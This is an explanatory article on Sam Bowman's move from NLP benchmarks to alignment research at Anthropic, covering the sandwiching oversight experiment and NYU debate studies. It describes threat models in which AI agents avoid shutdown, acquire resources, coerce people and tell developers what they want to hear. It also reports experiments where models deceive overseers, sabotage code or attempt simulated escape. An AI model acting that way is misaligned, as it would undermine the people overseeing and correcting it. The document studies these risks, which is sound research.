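# Sam Bowman's move from NYU to Anthropic

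## Why did Sam Bowman turn from language benchmarks to AI alignment?

Samuel R. Bowman is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. In 2016 he finished a doctorate at Stanford University and joined the faculty of New York University (NYU). He became known for benchmarks, shared tests that researchers use to score and compare language systems. Since the summer of 2022 he has worked on AI alignment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Alignment means getting an AI system to use its abilities for the goals its developers or users intend. He remains an associate professor at NYU, on leave.

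Bowman explained the change in a 2021 paper, a 2022 blog post and a long 2023 interview. His first reason was that language models passed the benchmarks sooner than he and his colleagues had planned for.

### Four benchmarks and how fast models passed them

As a student, Bowman wanted to find out whether neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, could understand a sentence. He settled on a task called natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). In *Podcast episode* (2023), a conversation with Chris Potts, who co-supervised his doctorate with Chris Manning, Bowman recalled that there was too little data to get a network working well. The best expert-made collection held about a hundred examples,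 and a larger one held about 5,000.

So the Stanford group made its own dataset. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false. A conventional classifier that used words and word pairs got about 78% of the test items right, and a neural network did about as well.

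By 2017 the best networks were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, but Bowman suspected that they were less capable than their scores suggested. Nearly all the pairs described everyday photo scenes, so a network could get many of them right by memorising that dogs and frisbees go with being outdoors. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the ten appeared in the training data, so researchers could check whether a system had learned English or just the quirks of its training text. A type of network that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored about 72% on MultiNLI. Oddly, it did as well on the unfamiliar kinds of text as on the familiar ones, and Bowman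 told Potts six years later that he still did not know why.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) then introduced *GLUE*, a test of general ability that combined nine existing tasks into one average score. A system had to judge, for instance, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Bowman hoped scores would climb gradually over a long period, but *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a rise from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by 24 May 2019, against 87.1 for people. By early July a model had reached 88.4. One of the nine tasks, working out what a pronoun refers to, had looked so hard that the developers of Google's BERT model left it out of their results, but within a year or so other models got 90% of it right.

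In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks, chosen because most college-educated English speakers could do them and existing systems could not. In one task, the system has to identify the likely cause of an event. In another, it has to decide whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. Less than two years after SuperGLUE's launch, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 on it, compared with a human score of 89.8, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

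The human scores set a fairly low bar. GLUE's came from non-experts who had read brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human score on one SuperGLUE task came from five crowd workers voting on 100 items. A model that beats such a score on average may still fail at things any reader can do. It is harder to dismiss how quickly the models improved, and Bowman's later argument rests on that speed.

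### The argument about underclaiming

Many of Bowman's colleagues were more struck by how easily the same models failed. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that some of them had overcorrected for hype by publishing misleading claims about what models could not do.

Researchers often cited an old system's failures as if they applied to current systems. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small, automatically generated additions to a reading test fooled the best programs of the day. One of those programs scored 39 on the harder version of the altered test, while a 2019 model scored 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general. Bowman also sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

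Other cases concerned what a result means. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepted this argument but objected to papers that cited it as evidence about how well models perform. He was even more wary of tests that people build by searching for questions a particular model gets wrong, because the model's low score then follows from how they chose the questions. He pointed out that the same procedure could produce a test on which a careful human scores zero. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure name the kind of model and say whether it is much weaker than the best available and whether the test was designed to trick it.

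Bowman argued that understating what language systems can do could cause harm in two ways. The nearer-term harm was to researchers' credibility. A company that sees a system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it can't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings that it is biased. In the longer term, nobody can prepare for powerful AI while misjudging how close it is. He spent several pages on catastrophic risks, which NLP papers rarely discussed. He found none of the arguments for such risks conclusive, but knew of no straightforward refutation. If the arguments were sound, he thought the field should shift effort from scaling models up to making them safe. Otherwise, NLP researchers could do some good by showing where the arguments went wrong.

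The paper appeared in October 2021, months before the leave began, so Bowman had these worries before he worked at Anthropic. He was already talking to people there, and in the acknowledgements he thanks Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, for comments on a draft. While still an assistant professor, he had also written for the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page that companies would probably keep putting AI into high-stakes uses without conclusive evidence of its robustness, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents.

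In the 2023 interview, Potts argued the other side, that exaggeration harms people now. Potts gave the illustrative example of an email from someone who wants to screen job applications with a model trained on film reviews, and expected to hear soon from lawyers planning to run contracts through ChatGPT. Potts wanted to tell such people flatly that their plans cannot work, even if that undersells the technology a little. Bowman replied that he had been writing about how researchers talk to one another, and agreed that hype in the press does damage. He called using a film-review model to sort job applicants an "enormous red flag" and said researchers can show this with honest evidence. He worried about the field splitting into people convinced that models work and people convinced that they don't.

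Bowman and Potts had already run into the difficulty. In a 2022 exchange on Twitter, Bowman maintained that language models handle negation well, and Potts that they handle it badly. Both turned out to be right, because the models handled negation well when the problem was part of a short, natural story but failed when Potts posed it as a semanticist's exercise.

Bowman has the stronger argument on the narrower question, since none of Potts's examples requires a false statement. But his reply doesn't resolve the practical worry. Someone who answers with a blunt "no" loses credibility with a company that has seen its system succeed, but loses much less with a stranger who hasn't tried the system yet, and Potts had the stranger in mind.

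### The case for working on alignment

In 2022 Bowman set out his full reasoning in a post on the NYU website introducing the Alignment Research Group (ARG), which he was starting there. He wrote that models had matched people on most of the tests that the field took seriously in 2018 or 2019, and had done so faster than he or professional forecasters expected. Much of the progress was also unplanned. OpenAI did not design GPT-3 to pick up a task from a few examples or to work through a problem in written steps, yet it could do both. Companies had reason to keep building larger models because new abilities would probably pay for the training, even if nobody knew in advance what those abilities would be.

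Bowman then forecast that another decade or so of such progress could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. He left aside whether the systems would be conscious or good at controlling robots, because the consequences would be enormous either way. Even if the systems did as they were told, a government could use them to assign the equivalent of one censor or intelligence officer to every citizen. Their owners could also replace professional workers on a large scale and gather the resulting wealth and power.

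Bowman expected people to set models up as agents that write a plan, carry out its steps and revise it as results come in. Such a system could disobey people because almost any simple goal, pursued without limit, gives it a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. His toy example is a system told to maximise the profit from a product. Coercing customers and overpowering regulators would both help it do so. Bowman named only two hard requirements for the danger. The system must be competent enough, and its reasoning must be too opaque for people to audit or supervise reliably. He thought that continued scaling would plausibly meet the first requirement and that deep learning meets the second by default.

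Ordinary training might hide the problem. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. If they use it to make a model truthful and it appears to work, a model with little grasp of its own situation has probably learned something like "try to tell the truth". A model that understands who its developers are may instead have learned to say whatever its developers believe, even when they are wrong. The two models give the same answers as long as the developers are right.

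That example points to the part of alignment Bowman took up first, scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems reliably even when they outperform their supervisors at the task. RLHF works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman tried one way of studying the problem.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from goals to power-seeking. The reasoning holds for a system that pursues its goal "arbitrarily well", but it was an open question whether trained language models would do that. Bowman conceded that the really bad behaviours need an awareness of circumstances that he did not see in the models of 2022. He found this only partly reassuring, because it also meant that nobody could yet study the danger with ordinary experiments. He called the details debatable, but found it intuitive that building something strategic, fast and able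 to copy itself is dangerous unless we are very sure how it works.

Bowman saw two possible responses. Governments could stop all research worldwide that might lead to powerful AI, but this would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and would sacrifice most of the benefits. Alternatively, people could make sure that every sufficiently powerful system is built and used responsibly. Someone would have to develop alignment techniques that work, every group capable of building such systems would have to adopt them, and society would have to hold the operators democratically accountable. Bowman preferred the second response and chose to work on the technical part because many of its open problems looked like NLP research. He estimated that only a couple of hundred people were doing such work, with about a thousandth of the funding that went into speeding up AI progress.

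He recommended Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, among other places, for safety work, but acknowledged that some of the labs on his list might also be doing some of the most dangerous work in the field. His reason for joining them anyway was that their safety efforts needed to succeed. He also addressed the suspicion that AI safety was just another name for Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He answered, "A little, but not really", explaining that people in the movement had drawn his attention to some of the ideas but had no special claim on them.

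### Aligned to whose goals?

Potts found the word "alignment" confusing and pressed Bowman on it. Bowman divided building a system into two parts, giving it knowledge of language and the world, and conveying what its makers want from it. He called the second part alignment. Potts replied that this describes what everyone in AI does all day. Bowman said the term is useful for thinking about future systems, because a model might already know perfectly well how to do what you want and still not do it.

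Potts then asked whose wants these are. A system could serve people living now or people in the future, the wealthy or the poor, and whichever its makers choose, others lose. Bowman separated two problems in reply. Technical alignment is about making a system steerable, for any definition of "we". AI governance is about who that "we" is, and about the power that collects in the few companies that own general-purpose systems. He was not sure that the two problems can be fully separated, but thought a researcher could make progress on steering that would be hard to make if all these questions were treated as one.

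The separation is convenient for a technical researcher, but Bowman's own scenario shows its drawback. A state that wants a censor for every citizen also needs systems that reliably follow instructions. Better steering helps whoever controls the systems, so his plan needs governance work as much as technical work. He told Potts that he wanted to see both, but that someone trained in linguistics and NLP was not in a great position to lead on policy.

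### How other NLP researchers saw the risk

Bowman had some evidence about his colleagues' opinions from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field on which he was the last-named author. It ran in May and June 2022 and was meant for researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 were in that group, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

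| Statement | Agreed, fully or weakly |
|---|---|
| AI could plausibly bring change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 73% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
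| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% |

The 36% agreed only that a disaster was plausible, which is a much weaker claim than that it was likely. Some respondents objected that the comparison to nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder, so Michael and colleagues treated the figure as an underestimate of serious concern. Others disliked talk of AI making "decisions", since people choose the data, the design and the uses. The sample leaned towards Americans (58%, against 35% of members of the field's main association) and Twitter users.

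A sizable minority of respondents therefore shared Bowman's worry, and most shared his belief that AI could transform society. Far fewer thought that scaling alone would solve the field's problems, though Bowman's forecast relied on new ideas as well as bigger models. He attributed part of the remaining disagreement to how the case had been made, writing in a forum comment that "clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments" were turning academics away.

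### From a visiting position to a long-term leave

Bowman's move to Anthropic began as a temporary visit that was later extended. In May 2022, while recruiting alignment researchers for NYU, he mentioned that he would also hold a visiting position at Anthropic over the coming year. The Org's *Sam Bowman*, a company directory profile, dates his start there to June 2022. NYU gave him tenure and promoted him to associate professor at about this time, so he had a secure post to return to. In the ARG post he said he was on sabbatical, and in the February 2023 interview he was still talking about what he would do as it ended.

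Bowman's leave from NYU grew longer instead. On an older NYU homepage, he called it an extended research leave, "2022 through at least 2025". He was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, and he still advised research at NYU but took no new students. A copy of his personal homepage archived by March 2025 lists him as leading a research division on technical AI safety. According to MATS's *Sam Bowman*, a 2026 profile from a research training programme, he leads a group working on alignment and on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. The group focuses particularly on evaluation, so Bowman still works on testing what models do, as he did when he built SNLI.

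Bowman has not resigned from NYU. He writes on his current homepage that he is on "long-term leave" from the university, where he is "officially" an associate professor. The biography in the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, online in September 2026, describes the same arrangement but uses the past tense for his work there ("When I was active at NYU").

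## What did the 2022 oversight experiment test, and what did it show?

In 2022, no AI system yet outperformed people at most tasks, so researchers studying scalable oversight could not observe people trying to supervise one. A few months into his leave, Bowman led an experiment that instead paired a model with people who were at a disadvantage on a particular task. The participants did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. Later studies suggest that part of the gain came from what the participants already knew, and that the gain can disappear with stronger models.

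### The sandwiching proposal

The design came from Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Cotra suggested practising on models that already had more knowledge of some subject than many people do but didn't reliably use it. GPT-3, for example, probably had more medical knowledge than most people, but it didn't reliably give the best health advice it could.

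Cotra's method, called sandwiching, needs a model that could do a task better than a group of non-experts but not as well as a group of experts. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model, using the oversight technique the researchers are testing. They may retrain the model, but they can't consult the experts or use anything the experts have written, because no such experts will exist once models surpass everyone. They stop when they believe the model does the task reliably. In the outer loop, the experts grade the result, the researchers improve their technique, and the non-experts try again.

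Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the version that Bowman's team ran, which simplified the proposal in two ways. Participants only talked to the model and then gave their own answers, and the team didn't use the results to retrain it. The team also chose tests with answer keys, so it didn't need experts to grade the answers. The experiment tested whether people chatting with an unreliable model could give better answers than either the people or the model alone. The team called chatting a "trivial baseline strategy" and meant it as a standard for cleverer methods to beat.

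### How the experiment worked

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anthropic had used RLHF to make it helpful. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options each from two tests. MMLU collects exam questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. QuALITY, which Bowman had helped build at NYU, has questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 words. The model received the whole passage, but participants were made non-experts by a limit of five minutes per question, usually too little time to read it.

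Surge AI, a company that supplies people for such work, recruited five participants for each test. The team excluded one from each test for scoring too well to count as a non-expert. It thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though it couldn't fully rule out cheating. The remaining four in each test answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. For each question, they picked an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to certain. They then saw the correct answer, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

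The team also tested the model alone in several ways. It did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the most promising attempt.

| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best condition | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Group vote without the model | 66.0 | 50.0 |
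| Group vote with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tests, a person with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points. The headline gain of 36 points is larger because it compares the two group votes on QuALITY, 50.0% and 86.0%. The average individual gained 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. On MMLU, the group vote improved by only 12 points. With 100 questions in each condition, chance would produce a gap that big about 6% of the time.

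### Confident group answers were often wrong

To combine the four participants' answers, the team turned each person's confidence into a probability for every option. If someone chose B with 60% confidence, the team gave B a probability of 0.60 and split the other 0.40 equally among A, C and D. It then multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest product.

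Suppose a second person chooses A with 80% confidence, which leaves about 0.067 for each of the other options. A scores 0.133 × 0.80, or about 0.107, and B scores 0.60 × 0.067, or 0.04, so A wins. If a third person answers with 25% confidence, all four options get the same probability. This multiplies every score by 0.25, so A still wins.

This method gives confident people a lot of weight, which helps only if people are rarely certain and wrong. The team counted "certain" as 99%, so one person who is certain of C outvotes two people who choose B at 80%.

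In the experiment, the groups' most confident answers were wrong too often. The group vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, it reached 99% on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them. That makes about 16 wrong answers on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY, when 99% confidence should have meant about one on each. These errors matter more for oversight than the average score, because a supervisor would probably act on such confident answers without checking them again.

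The model also made individuals more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On QuALITY, their confidence was about ten points below their accuracy without the model, but almost matched it with the model's help.

### How participants cross-checked the model

Participants learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence their thinking. The model tended not to contradict itself within a conversation, so the interface had a reset button that wiped its memory of the chat. Participants used the button to ask about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and check whether the answers agreed.

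One MMLU question described a deed that allowed only single-family houses on lots of at least two acres, and asked for the legal name of such a restriction. The participant had the model define each of the four answer choices and say which one fit, then pasted in the whole question after a reset. Both times the model correctly chose "negative covenant".

On QuALITY, participants could check the model's claims against the story. They asked the model for a quotation and searched the text for it, or searched for a distinctive term the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun".

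Asking again after a reset can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Another MMLU question was about which leadership style got the most work out of subjects in a 1939 experiment. In separate chats, the model's answers ruled out the laissez-faire and authoritarian styles, so the participant chose the democratic style. The correct answer was authoritarian. The model had ranked laissez-faire leadership last in one chat and authoritarian leadership last in the next. This inconsistency was a warning sign, but the participant still went with the model's answer.

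### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

Bowman's team did not think its results showed that chatting with a model would be good enough for supervising more capable systems. Revealing the answers to participants had removed one of the hardest parts of sandwiching, which is judging whether a method is reliable enough to use without an answer key. The participants don't seem to have learned much from the answers, though, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Similar multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had in effect trained for the test. Excluding the two strongest participants also made it harder to see cases in which the model doesn't help.

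Readers also can't tell from the scores how the people and the model improved on each other. On MMLU, people alone and the model with a plain prompt both scored 57.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would be right on about 82% of the questions. Participants who answered what they knew and otherwise used the model's answer could therefore do much better than 57% without catching an error.

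Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this when they reanalysed the 2022 data in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the gap was wider in a second set of data from Bowman's team. One would expect this pattern if participants did best when they already knew the answer or simply accepted the model's. The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

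Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge would help little. They gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told them about the cross-checking methods from 2022. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three-quarters of the questions correctly. People scored 55% before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better to accept its original answer every time. Cross-examination sometimes worked. In 72 cases a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong, and in 40 of these the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

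In a second experiment, 106 people had about 20 minutes of online research per question to check an answer from GPT-4. They scored 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received research tips from the model, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. A comparison group of ten people who never saw the model's answers scored 73%.

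Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) returned to MMLU in *ChatBench*, using newer models and 396 questions. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o beat people working alone but did worse than GPT-4o alone. There was no such drop with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Users sometimes left out part of the question, which hurt both models' answers, but they also caught some mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes.

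These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 earlier experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In that review, teams of people and AI tended to outperform either one alone when the people were stronger, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The 2022 result on QuALITY is an exception, because the team beat the model even though the model was well ahead of people working alone. This is probably because participants had the story and could check the model's claims against it. QuALITY is therefore the better evidence that people can supervise a stronger model, at least when they have some way to check its claims.

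### Newer tests of the idea

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial close to Cotra's example of health advice, though they did not present it as sandwiching (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group that mostly used web searches or its own knowledge did significantly better than the people using models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message left out information the model needed. When a model did mention a relevant condition, users often failed to include it in their answer.

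Participants in the 2022 experiment could paste in an exam question that contained everything the model needed. A patient, however, has to decide which symptoms to mention and may leave out information that even a model with expert knowledge would need.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues did use the sandwich design in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), and they tried to solve this communication problem. A user who wants a website may be unable to describe it in detail. Their system divides the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system then writes a specification, and the researchers count how many of the user's hidden requirements it meets.

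With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 35.9% after an ordinary conversation to 55.4%, a relative improvement of 54%. But Google's coding tool reached 46.4% without asking the user anything, and the improvement over that tool was only 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 61.8% and Anthropic's coding tool scored 59.7%. AI models played both the user and the judge in these tests, which covered 37 websites, so the figures show little about how well real non-experts would do. The study also measures whether a model has understood what someone wants, which is a different problem from catching a model's false claims.

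### What happens when models match the experts?

Sandwiching works only while some people are better than the model at the chosen task. This is largely no longer true of MMLU, where developers now report scores above the 90% estimated for experts. Memorized questions may account for part of those scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that 13.8% of MMLU questions were contaminated, meaning they had probably appeared in the models' web training data, and that rewording questions lowered six models' scores by an average of seven points. Even so, a new sandwiching experiment on MMLU would have little room to show an improvement.

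Once the model is as good as the experts, non-experts can get an expert-level score by agreeing with everything it writes, so the experiment can't distinguish careful supervision from blind trust. The experts also stop being a reliable check, because when they disagree with the model, either may be wrong. This had already begun to happen when Chang and colleagues prepared their questions. They ran OpenAI's o1 model on the test and manually rechecked the questions it got "wrong", partly to find errors in the answer key.

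Researchers can move to harder questions, such as those in GPQA, which was made at NYU, but models catch up on those too. They can also withhold information from the supervisors, as the time limit on QuALITY did. This can work no matter how good models become, but it tests supervisors who lack information, whereas future supervisors may lack the ability to follow the work at all.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method for problems that no single expert can solve. Specialists who don't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one from their own field. Suppose each question has four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, they will rule out its answer one time in three, so if they rule out 10% of all its answers, about 30% are wrong. Researchers can therefore estimate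 the model's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers, but the specialists' judgements must be right.

Another option is to let AI systems do the supervising. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. The overseer had to find a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot sabotage in a computer program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer. The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, and took the ratings from a website where users compare models' answers. A gap of 400 points means users prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven.

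At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the sabotage game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is barely above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each have a 70% chance of success would both succeed only 49% of the time.

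The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models deceived their overseers because the researchers told them to, so these percentages are not forecasts of how often real oversight would succeed. How success changes with ability may be more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained no advantage, which is desirable in an oversight method. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

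Four years after Bowman's experiment, none of this work appears to have become routine practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 paper, notes progress "in limited scenarios" but finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using such an oversight protocol in production.

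## What became of the alignment research at NYU?

While Bowman was leading the oversight experiment at Anthropic, he was also setting up the Alignment Research Group (ARG) at NYU to work on the same problem. Its members ran experiments on debate, in which two sides argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. They also wrote a difficult science test that AI companies now use to compare models, and showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Nearly all of this work dates from 2022 and 2023. Some of the leading researchers have since left NYU, but the group still existed in July 2026, when NYU announced a small gift to it from Microsoft.

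### A loose group with several funders

In May 2022 Bowman began recruiting for a research center that would focus on experiments with large language models. It was inspired by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He told applicants that his job at Anthropic would make him a less hands-on mentor for the first year, so he wanted people who could work fairly independently. Applicants for the most junior position could qualify with a few thoughtful forum posts.

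The ARG was looser than a center. Bowman introduced it in a post on the NYU website, where he wrote that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people". He meant the new label to signal that he and about a dozen other researchers would choose projects with the risks of powerful AI in mind. The ARG overlapped with other NYU groups, and its home page refers readers to researchers' own pages for publications and funding. The best guides to which work was the group's are therefore the projects Bowman named in his post and the acknowledgements in the papers.

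NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* advertised at least one post to start in 2023. The job paid at least $90,000 a year on a renewable one-year contract and involved leading projects and supervising junior researchers. The group offered "30+ high-end GPUs on a good day" and some cloud computing. That was far too little to train a leading model, but the debate experiments mostly needed people.

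Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records a round of $14,459,002 in April 2022, shared among 24 recipients including Bowman, but does not list individual amounts. The other recipients include He He, another NYU professor, and Gabriel Recchia, who later reanalysed the data from the 2022 oversight experiment. For another project, in which Bowman would develop a dataset and methods for alignment research, Open Philanthropy recommended giving $40,000, spread over three years, to a nonprofit called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and not to NYU. Bowman's debate research also had support from Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the US National Science Foundation, and OpenAI gave the team free use of GPT-4.

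### Two experiments in which debate did not help

The ARG's first project was on debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed training AI systems to win debates before a human judge. The judge may know much less than the debaters, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Telling the truth is then the best way to win, as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

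Bowman's NYU colleagues had already tried a simpler version. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), they hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman's team also used at Anthropic. The writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, and picked up to three short quotations as evidence. Whenever a judge chose their answer, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

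The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They always saw the story, sometimes with the quotations for both answers, and sometimes with the arguments as well. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. In about half the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had found it the most tempting. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after being misled.

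One possible explanation was that neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. It also used only the better half of a pool of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes and could decline to answer. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals as well. The drop was small enough to be due to chance. The arguments still made no reliable difference when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

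### A judge who cannot read the story

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result from a different design. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team and six members of the research team. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the interface marked genuine quotations so that nobody could invent evidence.

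Judges could question the debaters. After each round they gave each answer a probability and decided whether to go on. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who calls it 50/50 at the start and stops there scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25, while one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they really believed and stopping once another round would tell them little.

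For comparison, the team ran sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also repeated both arrangements with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, but kept human judges.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
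| GPT-4 on both sides | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as sole adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges did ten points better with two human debaters than with one human adviser, a gap that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Human debate was also the only arrangement in which judges' average score was higher than the −1 they could get by giving up at the start. But when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Confident mistakes had also been a problem in Bowman's Anthropic experiment.

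Debate helped here but not in the earlier studies. Michael and colleagues point out that the earlier judges could skim the story themselves, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. The new judges had only the arguments to go on. They could also ask for clarification, and a debater could never be sure of having the last word, which made lying riskier. The team introduced all these changes together, so it can't tell from the results which of them mattered.

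The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments, while the later team compared two advisers with one. None of the later judges saw quotations for both answers without arguments, although in the first study quotations alone had worked at least as well as quotations with arguments. Some of the ten points may therefore come from seeing evidence for both sides. The later team also chose a deliberately harsh comparison, since its lone adviser was right only half the time and an ordinary AI assistant would probably be right more often.

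Mistakes in the two human settings had different causes. In 52% of the wrong decisions with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the wrong decisions after debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues expected better debaters to reduce the mistakes in debate and better liars to worsen those in consultation. The averages in the table fit this prediction if GPT-4 counts as a weak debater, since judges did better with humans than with GPT-4 in debate and worse in consultation. But neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones, so this is weak evidence for how debate would work with stronger AI.

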